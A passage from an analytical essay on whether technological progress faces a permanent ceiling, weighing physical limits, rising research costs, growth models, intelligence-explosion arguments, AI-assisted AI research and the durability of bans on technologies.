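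He admits that such growth could happen if people came to value some experience enough, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related doubt in a reply to Hanson, quoted in a comment on the forum version of *This Can't Go On*. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. Ord wrote that even if they are right, we don't know how high the finite maximum on the value of those states is.

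The argument makes endless 2 percent growth very implausible, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. It therefore gives little support to the bounded-progress view, because an economy could grow a trillion-fold and still be far below one present-day economy per atom. Karnofsky thinks gradual stagnation is less likely than a burst of much faster growth that reaches the limits, perhaps driven by advanced AI. Someone who expects transformative change can agree that growth must end, but expect it to end only after that change.

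### Far away in level, close in time

If capability grows 2 percent a year, headroom of ten billion lasts only about 1,160 years. The table shows how long different amounts of headroom last at that rate and at a doubling every two years, the pace of computing power for much of the twentieth century.

| Headroom | Years at 2% a year | Years if doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 7 |
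| 1,000 | 349 | 20 |
| 1 million | 698 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 1,163 | 66 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 4,651 | 266 |
| 10⁷⁰ | 8,139 | 465 |

Each tenfold rise in the ceiling gives exponential growth another 116 years at 2 percent a year, or fewer than seven at the faster rate. So even a large mistake about where the ceiling lies barely changes the date when growth would reach it. If Karnofsky's count of atoms were a million times too low, growth at 2 percent could continue for about another 700 years.

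Vinding gives several examples. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much one kilogram of matter could compute under the laws of physics. His "ultimate laptop" would perform 10⁵¹ operations a second on 10³¹ bits, compared with about 10¹⁰ operations a second on 10¹⁰ bits for an ordinary computer when he wrote. That is around 10⁴⁰ times faster, but Lloyd calculated that computers would reach the limit in about 250 years if their speed doubled every two years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that such doubling could not last more than 600 years for any civilisation, even one that spread through space at the speed of light.

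Energy use grows more slowly but has less room to grow. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year, which is close to the historical rate and multiplies energy use by ten each century. The world uses about 18 trillion watts. In just over 400 years at that growth rate, it would use more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and in 1,300 years more than the Sun's entire output. According to an earlier post on Do the Math (2011), covering all the land on Earth with solar panels of 20 percent efficiency would supply about 600 times the energy people used then, enough for less than 280 years of growth.

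Nuclear fusion would not help much, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy adds this heat to the warmth the Earth receives from the Sun and calculates the temperature at which the planet would radiate it all back into space. After a little more than 400 years of growth in energy use, the surface would reach the boiling point of water. This limit applies to every source of power used on Earth, but not to industry in space.

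Murphy then argues that when energy and materials stop growing, the economy must soon stop too. Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources when their use levels off. If total output keeps growing tenfold per century, the physical part falls to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. If the non-physical part could never exceed, say, 75 percent of the economy, output could at most double after physical growth ended.

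I doubt anyone could corner the market so easily, since governments and rival sellers would have strong reasons to prevent it, and food has already become a much smaller share of spending in rich countries. But even if Murphy is right, his argument gives the bounded-progress view little support. He says himself that an end to growth in this sense need not end innovation. A treatment that stopped people ageing might need no more energy than the medicines it replaced, and a society that used 600 times as much energy as ours would probably already have changed beyond recognition.

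Exponential growth quickly uses up even enormous headroom, so the fact that growth at this rate must end within a few centuries doesn't mean we are near the ceiling, though people can easily confuse the two claims. Room for ten-billion-fold growth would last about 1,160 years at 2 percent a year and about 2,300 years at 1 percent, and the level at the end would be the same.

### Technologies that have little headroom left

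Vinding also argues, more favourably to the bounded-progress view, that several technologies the rest of the economy depends on are already close to their limits. Electric motors, for example, are 80 to 90 percent efficient by Murphy's estimate, so a perfect motor would get at most a quarter more work from the same electricity. LED lamps produce about ten times as much light per watt as incandescent bulbs, but the physical limit for white light is only about three times what LEDs produce now. If lighting continued to improve tenfold per century, it would reach that limit before 2100.

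Radio signals already travel at the speed of light, so no later invention can speed up communication as much as the telegraph did when it replaced messengers on horseback. Silicon transistors cannot shrink below the size of an atom, and Vinding points out that it is unclear whether another kind of hardware will keep computers improving when silicon cannot.

He expects the finished technologies to hold back the others by acting as bottlenecks, parts of a process that cannot be improved and so limit the whole. Suppose half the cost of making a product comes from steps that are already near their limits. Even if inventors made all the other steps free, the product would still cost half as much as before.

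Limits on efficiency are a good reason to expect slower growth in industries that depend on motors, lamps and pumps. They are a less convincing reason to deny transformative change, because efficiency is only one kind of capability. An electric motor that is 90 percent efficient can drive a fan or a surgical robot, and what it can accomplish depends on the rest of the machine. Medicine has no obvious measure on which it is already 90 percent of the way to a limit. The example of the finished product also applies only if people keep making the same product in the same way, and email largely replaced letters without requiring perfect mail vans.

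Caspar Oesterheld asked Vinding whether the physics behind the more distant limits could be wrong. Earlier predictions of limits often failed because people found ways around them, and some physicists have speculated about creating new universes. Vinding replies that the earlier predictions rested on guesses about food and natural resources, which were much less certain than the laws of physics. He adds that an error could go either way, so the real ceilings might be far lower than these calculations suggest. That seems fair, since a physical limit only rules out progress beyond it, and practical obstacles may stop progress long before that point.

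### Possible, but never achieved

If physics leaves so much room, a permanent limit near the present level would have to come from something else. According to Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, only an effective end to research and development could impose one. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* extends the conjecture to *all* capabilities that the laws of physics allow, but Bostrom's own version covers only the important basic ones, so it allows that some trivial capabilities may never be developed.

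He compares research to pouring sand into a large box, whose volume represents every capability that technology could provide. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Similarly, a field that nobody funds may benefit from better instruments and knowledge in other fields, until developing its technology takes only a tiny effort.

The conjecture would be false if some important technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. Bostrom adds that it could also fail if people were able to develop such a technology but never did, although research continued elsewhere. Imagine a project that needs 10,000 scientists for 200 years and produces nothing useful until the end. Every year, a government could reasonably decide to spend the money on something else. (Bostrom might reply that cheaper tools will one day let a small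 team do the same work in a few years.)

Comparing technological progress to sand filling a box makes the conjecture look safer than it is. Sand fills a box because the box has no sealed compartments and someone keeps pouring at a reasonable rate. If advances shrink quickly enough, progress can continue forever without filling the box. Bostrom doesn't claim the conjecture is certain, and he suggests that people who find the general idea plausible can look for exceptions.

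The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If no law ruled out some physical change, but nobody could bring it about whatever they knew, Deutsch says that this failure would itself be a regularity in nature. Scientists could test that regularity and try to explain it, so it would be a law of nature after all.

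If Deutsch is right, the right knowledge could achieve anything that physics permits. But his argument leaves open whether anyone will ever create that knowledge. The phrase "given the right knowledge" assumes away every difficulty that a researcher faces, including experiments that nobody can afford and ideas that nobody happens to have. A person could accept everything Deutsch says and still expect humanity to stop short of what physics permits. The bounded-progress view doesn't need a ceiling that no knowledge could remove, which is the kind Deutsch's claim rules out.

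### When difficulty is more than a long list of tasks

Bostrom's argument that a long series of feasible steps only takes time is persuasive when each step can be checked separately, but it fails when only the complete result can be checked. Suppose a combination lock has 20 dials with ten digits each. If each dial clicks when you set it correctly, you can solve them one at a time in at most 200 tries. If the lock gives no sign until all 20 digits are right, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations. Testing them all at one try per second would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

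Every try on the silent lock is easy, so being able to take each step is not enough to reach a goal. The steps must also be few enough to finish with the time and energy available, and people need some way to tell that they are making progress. The history of technology mostly resembles the clicking lock. A slightly better steam engine pumped slightly more water, so its builders knew they were making progress and could sell the engine to pay for the next one.

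Bostrom allows for the other type of difficulty by making an exception for complex systems that cannot tolerate errors and that nobody could test in parts. If a machine has 10,000 parts, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and a single fault ruins the machine, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of working. If engineers can test each part first and replace the bad ones, building the same machine is an ordinary manufacturing problem.

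In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because safety devices add complexity and new ways for things to go wrong. Bostrom gives the example of security guards. More guards make a site harder to attack from outside, but if an attacker has a 1 percent chance of recruiting any given guard, a site with 100 guards has a 63 percent chance of having at least one traitor. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that software had also run into a complexity barrier.

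Neither argument comes close to showing a general ceiling. Perrow showed that some systems will have accidents, not that nobody can build them, and airlines became much safer in the decades after his book. Programmers have written much larger programs since 2000 and sold them with many of their bugs, because most software can tolerate some errors. Living things are probably the best evidence against a low complexity barrier. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and evolution produced it by trial and error, although it took hundreds of millions of years.

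Bostrom also considers whether society might become too complex to manage. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding bureaucracy and infrastructure, and that they risk collapse when these bring too little benefit. Tainter's theory would support the bounded-progress view only if it predicted that societies level off instead of collapsing. Bostrom adds that it is unclear whether transformative technologies would need a much more complex society than today's.

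### Things people might never understand

Some problems may also be too complex for people to solve because the human brain can't grasp the ideas required. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to part of reality, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand that part. A monkey, for example, can't understand what an electron is, however long it tries. McGinn thought that humans are similarly unable to understand how brains produce consciousness, even though the explanation involves nothing supernatural.

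The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some features of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. But he thinks machines or our remote descendants might understand them, so he doesn't conclude that knowledge must stop at our limits.

Deutsch rejects the comparison with other animals because he thinks people can create explanations without any fixed limit, which makes them different in kind. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more advanced computer can, and he thinks human minds are universal in a similar sense. When an idea is too big to hold in your head, you can work on paper, use a computer or get help from a colleague.

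I find this only partly reassuring. A person can follow an explanation one piece at a time and still be unable to come up with it, and a universal computer can still be too slow to be useful. But nobody has identified an important technology that is beyond human understanding, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because a problem that people have not solved after 200 years looks the same whether they are close to the answer or incapable of finding it.

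Technology doesn't always depend on understanding. Farmers bred better sheep long before anyone knew about genes, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists explained how it reduces pain. Bostrom describes a more ambitious example called "uploading", in which researchers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and simulate it on a computer. He argues that with a good enough scan and enough computing power, they might succeed with only slightly more knowledge of how brains work than scientists have now. If so, people could copy a brain even if, as McGinn argues, they can't understand how it produces consciousness.

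### Would every route have to be blocked?

The silent lock could also be drilled open. Similarly, Bostrom argues that barriers would have to block every route to transformative change to prevent it, which he thinks is unlikely.

How unlikely a ceiling is depends on whether the routes past it would fail for separate reasons. Suppose each route has an 80 percent chance of being blocked. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that every route is blocked is about 51 percent with three routes and 11 percent with ten. If a single cause would block them all, the chance stays at 80 percent however many routes there are.

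The barriers facing one technology are mostly independent of those facing others. A limit on the size of transistors, for example, has no bearing on whether doctors can repair ageing cells. Someone who defends the bounded-progress view by listing each field's problems therefore has to be right about every field, including those that do not exist yet.

The position would be much stronger if a single cause limited progress in every field. The limits of the human mind are one candidate, since people do the research in every field, at least until machines can do it. Another is the cost of research, if each advance becomes more expensive in all fields at once.

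## If each advance costs more than the last, does progress stop?

Research has become more expensive in nearly every field where economists have measured it, but rising costs alone can slow progress without ever stopping it.

### How economists measure the difficulty of research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in something divided by the number of researchers working on it. If corn yields rise by 2 percent a year with 100 researchers, and decades later still rise by 2 percent a year with 400, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

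Firms report what they spend on research more often than how many researchers they employ, so Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result is the number of such workers the money could hire. This method also adjusts for differences in talent. If firms run out of brilliant recruits and hire less able people at lower pay, the new hires add less to the count.

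Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by about 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. The figure depends on whose spending counts as chip research. In a 2017 version of the paper, they tried several definitions and found falls by factors of 8 to 26.

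They found similar declines in crop research, in medicine and in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined. But by one measure, cotton research became more productive, and the productivity of some cancer research rose for about a decade after 1975 before falling.

Even if every field becomes harder, the economy might avoid this problem by moving to new fields, as it moved from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. To check this, Bloom and colleagues applied their method to the whole American economy. They measured improvement by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. It had halved about every 13 years, even though people kept inventing new kinds of product.

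Bloom and colleagues note that the search for entirely new products could still be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers have worked on improving existing ones. They think this unlikely, because it is hard to see why none of them would have joined the search for new products.

Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that total factor productivity should never be used to measure innovation. If they are right, the 41-fold figure loses most of its meaning, but the figures for chips and crops do not depend on that measure.

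Another critique, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, accepts that research has grown much faster than output but doubts that the reason is that ideas are getting harder to find. It compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating, either because the hill is steeper or because the engine has a fault. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that established firms may now do more research just to defend their market position, a fault that better institutions could fix. However, the blog Nintil reports that a follow-up study found the same decline in research productivity outside the United States, so a purely American fault would not explain it.

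Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and they suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. By their measure, going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. Research productivity in chip design therefore fell steeply in percentage terms even though it rose in absolute terms. By 2014, chip designers were adding about 3 million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with only 18 times the research effort, so each unit of effort added around 165,000 times as many transistors.

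### Growth that slows but never stops

Economists often describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because some researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. With constant effort, capability grows exponentially if β is 0 and by the same amount every year if β is 1.

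Suppose research effort never changes. Then δ × R^λ is a fixed number, c, and the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1−β). Moving all the A terms to one side gives A^(β−1) dA = c dt. Integrating both sides gives

A^β = A₀^β + βct,

where A₀ is capability at the start. After a long time the starting value hardly matters, and A grows in proportion to t^(1/β). If β is 2, for example, capability grows like the square root of time. Percentage growth gets ever slower for any β above 0, but capability still passes every level eventually.

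Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in capability. For chips this is about 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2, and for the American economy it is a little over 3. Chips therefore have much milder diminishing returns than the economy as a whole. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because firms did enough research to raise capability very quickly.

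The table shows capability under constant research effort, starting at 1 and growing at first by 1.5 percent a year.

| Years | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 million | 1,024 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁶⁵ | 29 million | 151 | 7.7 |

With β at 3, capability has no ceiling but needs about 22,000 years to rise tenfold. People living through such growth could easily mistake it for a plateau. This is the best support that rising research costs give the bounded-progress view, and it depends on how high β is. With β at 0.2, a thousandfold rise takes only about 1,000 years. (Total factor productivity is also a poor guide to particular capabilities. A cure for ageing might come long before the economy's productivity had risen tenfold.)

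By the same equation, if λ is 1, each doubling of capability takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. That means eight times as much if β is 3, twice as much if β is 1, and only 15 percent more if β is 0.2. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and a 15 percent increase with each doubling compounds to roughly the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues found.

Actual growth has been much steadier than in the table because research effort has not stayed constant. If effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, capability eventually grows exponentially at λ/β times that rate. American research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year, so with λ at 1 and β at 3, productivity should have grown by about 1.4 percent a year, which is close to the actual rate. Growth can continue at that pace only as long as research effort keeps growing exponentially.

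### Recombining ideas

New ideas often combine old ones, so every discovery adds material for later ones. The economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of growth on this in 1998. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and 200 can form 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. Even if nearly all the pairs are useless, researchers would not run out of new ones to try. Weitzman concluded that growth would eventually depend on how many promising combinations people could afford to develop.

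Jones later asked how good the best combination would be. Suppose each combination has a random quality score, with an average of 1 and higher scores exponentially rarer. The best of 1,000 combinations will score about 7.5 on average, the best of a million about 14, and the best of a billion about 21. Returns diminish severely, because each additional 7 points or so requires testing a thousand times as many combinations.

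But the number of combinations can rise fast enough to make up for it. If each ingredient can be either in or out, ten ingredients give about 1,000 combinations, 20 give about a million, and 30 give about a billion. Every ten new ingredients therefore raise the best score by about 7 points, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the best score does too.

Recombination could therefore keep growth exponential even though good ideas are rare. It still needs an exponentially growing supply of ingredients, which in Jones's theory comes from a growing number of researchers. Somebody must also be able to find the best combination. But 300 ingredients can be combined in about 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than there are atoms in the galaxy, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

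If quality has a maximum, recombination cannot exceed it. For example, if no possible combination scores above 20, further testing can only bring the best one found closer to 20. Recombination also doesn't overturn the findings of Bloom and colleagues, because researchers were already combining ideas throughout the decades the study covered, and research productivity fell despite any help this gave.

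### Bottlenecks

Vinding expects bottlenecks to slow industry, and they can slow research too. Suppose testing a drug candidate takes 100 days, of which 90 are spent on analysis and ten on waiting for cells to grow. If analysis becomes ten times faster, the test takes 19 days. Even if analysis becomes instantaneous, the test still takes ten days, so speeding up analysis alone can't make the test more than ten times faster.

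In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) applies a similar argument, made by the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, to computer programs. He writes that if nine-tenths of a program's component processes can speed up and the rest cannot, the program can become at most ten times faster. This is true if the components take equal time. If the tenth that cannot speed up takes half of the running time, the program can become at most twice as fast, and if it takes a thousandth, at most 1,000 times as fast.

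A bottleneck also lasts only as long as the slow step is necessary and impossible to improve. A laboratory might find cells that grow faster, or replace the cells with a computer model. If the slow step improves by 1 percent a year, the whole process will eventually improve by about 1 percent a year.

The effect of a bottleneck also depends on whether it is in the product or in the research. An engine part that cannot be improved may limit what the engine can do. Experiments that always take at least ten days limit how fast researchers can learn, but they can keep learning at that speed as long as there is something left to discover.

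### Could more intelligent machines outrun the difficulty?

Economists who use the growth equation usually assume the researchers are human. If machines did research, and their discoveries made them better researchers, each advance would also increase the effort available for the next. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a strong version of this idea, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the hundredth generation will be about 13,800 times as intelligent as the original.

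Chalmers thought a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to a further gain of significantly more than 10 percent. His evidence was Alan Turing, who he thought was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad replies that this one example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that proportional gains would continue through many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together.

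Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easily fooled fish near the surface first and are left with deeper, warier ones. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad concedes that machines would be better than people at absorbing a large body of existing knowledge, but he says the remaining discoveries would be harder for them too.

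Small declines in the percentage gain have a large effect when they compound. Suppose the first machine generation gains 10 percent in intelligence and each later percentage gain is 95 percent as large as the one before. Intelligence then never exceeds about seven times its starting level. If each generation instead adds the same absolute amount as the first, the hundredth is 11 times as intelligent as the original, and there is no ceiling. Both results are far below the roughly 13,800-fold increase that a constant 10 percent gain would produce over a hundred generations.

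Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits, and thinks that claims of explosive growth require extraordinary evidence. But he argues only against sustained accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, and he writes that falling research productivity may not severely threaten work that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

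That makes Thorstad a careful defender of something close to the bounded-progress view. He accepts modest advances, doubts enormous ones and explains what would hinder them. But he does not claim a permanent ceiling. He notes that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. Someone could agree with all his objections and still expect that rise.

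The growth equation shows where he and Chalmers disagree. If machines do all the research and their research effort rises in proportion to their capability, we can replace R with A. With λ at 1, capability then grows at a rate proportional to A^(2−β). Percentage growth accelerates if β is below 1, stays constant if β is exactly 1, and slows if β is higher. It would therefore slow for the economy as a whole, where β is around 3, but accelerate for chips, where β is around 0.2.

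This is a problem for one of Thorstad's arguments. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that computers had been doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that effort was not constant, since chip research rose 18-fold. But if research effort kept pace with capability, difficulty that rises as slowly as it did for chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's argument therefore also depends on his claim that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.

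### What happened to the performance data

Thorstad based that claim on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, users had applied exponentially more computing power, but performance had improved at best linearly. Thorstad added that the number of transistors in the best circuits had grown about 33-million-fold in 50 years, yet nobody would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

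The survey describes systems from before the recent rise of AI, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but the general pattern has lasted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, have risen by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute (the computing power used to train a system) has been multiplied by the same factor. This has held across many orders of magnitude. Thorstad could call it another case in which inputs grow exponentially while results grow only linearly.

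But a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent over a long match, and one rated 800 points above should score about 100 times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Neither scale by itself measures how much the player has improved at anything else.

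Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that showed consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had. In 2025 researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed one. They estimated how long a software task could be, measured by the time it takes a human, for AI systems to have a 50% chance of completing it. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the kind of trend Thorstad asked for, although the tasks cover only part of what people mean by intelligence.

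It doesn't refute his argument about inputs, because the growth came with enormous increases in investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. We still need to know whether the help better AI gives in making further improvements outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

### Is AI already offsetting the rising difficulty?

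AI now helps develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff at first wrote code themselves, then asked chatbots for short snippets, and since 2025 have used agents that can write and edit whole files.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether this help is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities and check whether the result is greater than 1.

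Two of the three quantities have estimates. One is the return to research, λ/β in the growth equation. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has roughly tripled too, so the estimated return is about 1. The other quantity is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, estimated at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch index.

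The remaining quantity is how much research productivity rises as AI becomes more capable. It would have to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, per index point to bring the product up to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports about their own work, that the increase has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives about 0.6. If λ and β are both 1, each 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further percentage gains about 1 percent harder, and AI's help offsets about 0.6 percent, or more than half of the added difficulty. On these figures, with a constant supply of researchers and computing power, efficiency would grow roughly as t^2.4 instead of in a straight line. This is much faster, but the percentage growth rate would still fall over time.

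These estimates are very rough. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold, for small systems, to tenfold. With the tenfold figure, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7 percent, which AI would already have passed. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be more than tripling each year. If it is quadrupling while efficiency still triples, the threshold is about 19 percent.

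The evidence for the 9 percent is no firmer. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times. People may misjudge their own productivity, and writing code faster does not speed up the rest of research by the same amount. The reported gains have been growing, though, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose". They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

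One of those reasons is that AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a system requires two processes, and the total computing needed is the sum of what each needs. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When both are 100, A is 50. If AI raises A₂ to a million but cannot improve A₁, A rises only to just under 100. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and while it lasts it could look like the start of an explosion.

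*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that AI agents can now contribute to advanced research by themselves but pick only the low-hanging fruit. It compares such an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot could reach only the lower branches, it would bring in one large harvest and then leave people with the same high branches as before. A series of taller robots could keep adding to the harvest by reaching higher branches.

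Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck. If a laboratory needs a certain amount of it for every new idea, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

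Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider the whole economy and reach a more dramatic result. Automated research in one field can help other fields, and the extra economic output it generates can fund more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. Real growth cannot become infinite, so the model predicts only extreme acceleration until something the model leaves out slows it.

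The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article on the same work, explains that the basic model also assumes no bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, additional AI workers would become less and less useful and growth would trail off, unless automation spread to new tasks quickly enough. The article adds that if the feedback is only just strong enough to produce explosive growth, that growth may take decades to become noticeable.

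*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) casts more doubt on models in which growth becomes infinite. Each generation of AI takes some time to produce the next, and growth can become infinite at a definite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation took at least a month, there could be at most 120 in ten years, and 120 finite improvements add up to a finite total. That total could still be enormous, because growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

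### What would turn a slowdown into a stop

Rising difficulty slows progress, but if research effort stays constant, it creates a ceiling only if there is some finite level of capability at which further research achieves nothing. For example, capability could not level off at 200 if research at that level would still produce even a small improvement, because continued research would eventually push it past 200.

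In the earlier example where each gain was 90 percent of the last, capability approaches 200 but never reaches it. Each gain is a tenth of the remaining distance, so the research needed for one more point rises without limit as capability nears 200. In the growth equation, the research needed for one more point also keeps rising, but it is finite at every level. The table compares the two, with the research needed for one more point set to 1 at a capability of 100.

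| Capability | Cost of a point, ceiling at 200 | Cost of a point, β = 3 and no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 125 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 175 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 190 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 199 | 100 | 4.0 |

Up to 150, the process without a ceiling looks more hopeless than the one with a ceiling. Records of rising research costs, like those of Bloom and colleagues, therefore cannot show that a ceiling exists until capability is close to it. Anyone who expects progress to end needs a separate reason to think that research will eventually achieve nothing more.

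A law of nature can set a ceiling for a particular method, as Carnot's limit does for heat engines. A bottleneck can also set one if the product requires a step that is hard to improve and no other design avoids it. To limit technology as a whole, these constraints would have to apply to every design that could bring transformative change, and the evidence on research costs doesn't show that they do. Capability would also have a ceiling if research effort shrank fast enough. If it fell by 1 percent each year, all future research would add up to only about 100 years of research at today's rate.

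## Could people stop progress, by choice or otherwise?

Progress could also end because research ends. People might deliberately give up research, lose the means to do it in a collapse, or become too few to continue it.

### Bostrom's conditions for a deliberate stop

Bostrom accepts that attitudes or institutions might arise that block further development, either by design or as a side effect. He argues that for them to cause a permanent plateau, enough people would have to turn against a process of innovation that now looks almost unstoppable. Their opposition would have to stop development in every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. Whatever brought this about would also have to do so without transforming human life. For example, a government that used mind-control technology to make everybody content with existing machines would stop research, but it would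 already have changed the human condition.

A ban would have to be extremely reliable to stop progress permanently. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving any given year. It has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If each of 195 countries instead has its own 0.1 percent chance per year of leaving the ban, and one departure is enough to restart research, the ban has only a 14 percent chance of lasting ten years.

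These figures assume that the risk never falls. It might fall under the kind of very stable political system that Bostrom imagines, with much greater powers of surveillance and population control. But surveillance on that scale might itself count as a fundamental change, though it might not if ordinary policing were enough. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees in a country of 16 million, and people there still worked, raised children and grew old much as people did elsewhere, but that state lasted only 41 years.

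### What people have given up so far

Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline replaced it. Part of the reason was that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. But airlines did not want a successor even for ocean routes, which the ban did not cover, because Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. People abandoned supersonic travel mostly because of its cost, much as they stopped pursuing the air-speed record, and they could return to it if the cost fell. In early 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft, and a few months later President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

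Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit it, for reasons that have little to do with cost. A small team can still break such a ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Much of the scientific opposition to heritable human gene editing is also about timing. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. People who hold that view want a delay and may change their minds once those conditions are met. Others object to ever altering human heredity, but later legislators can repeal any resulting ban.

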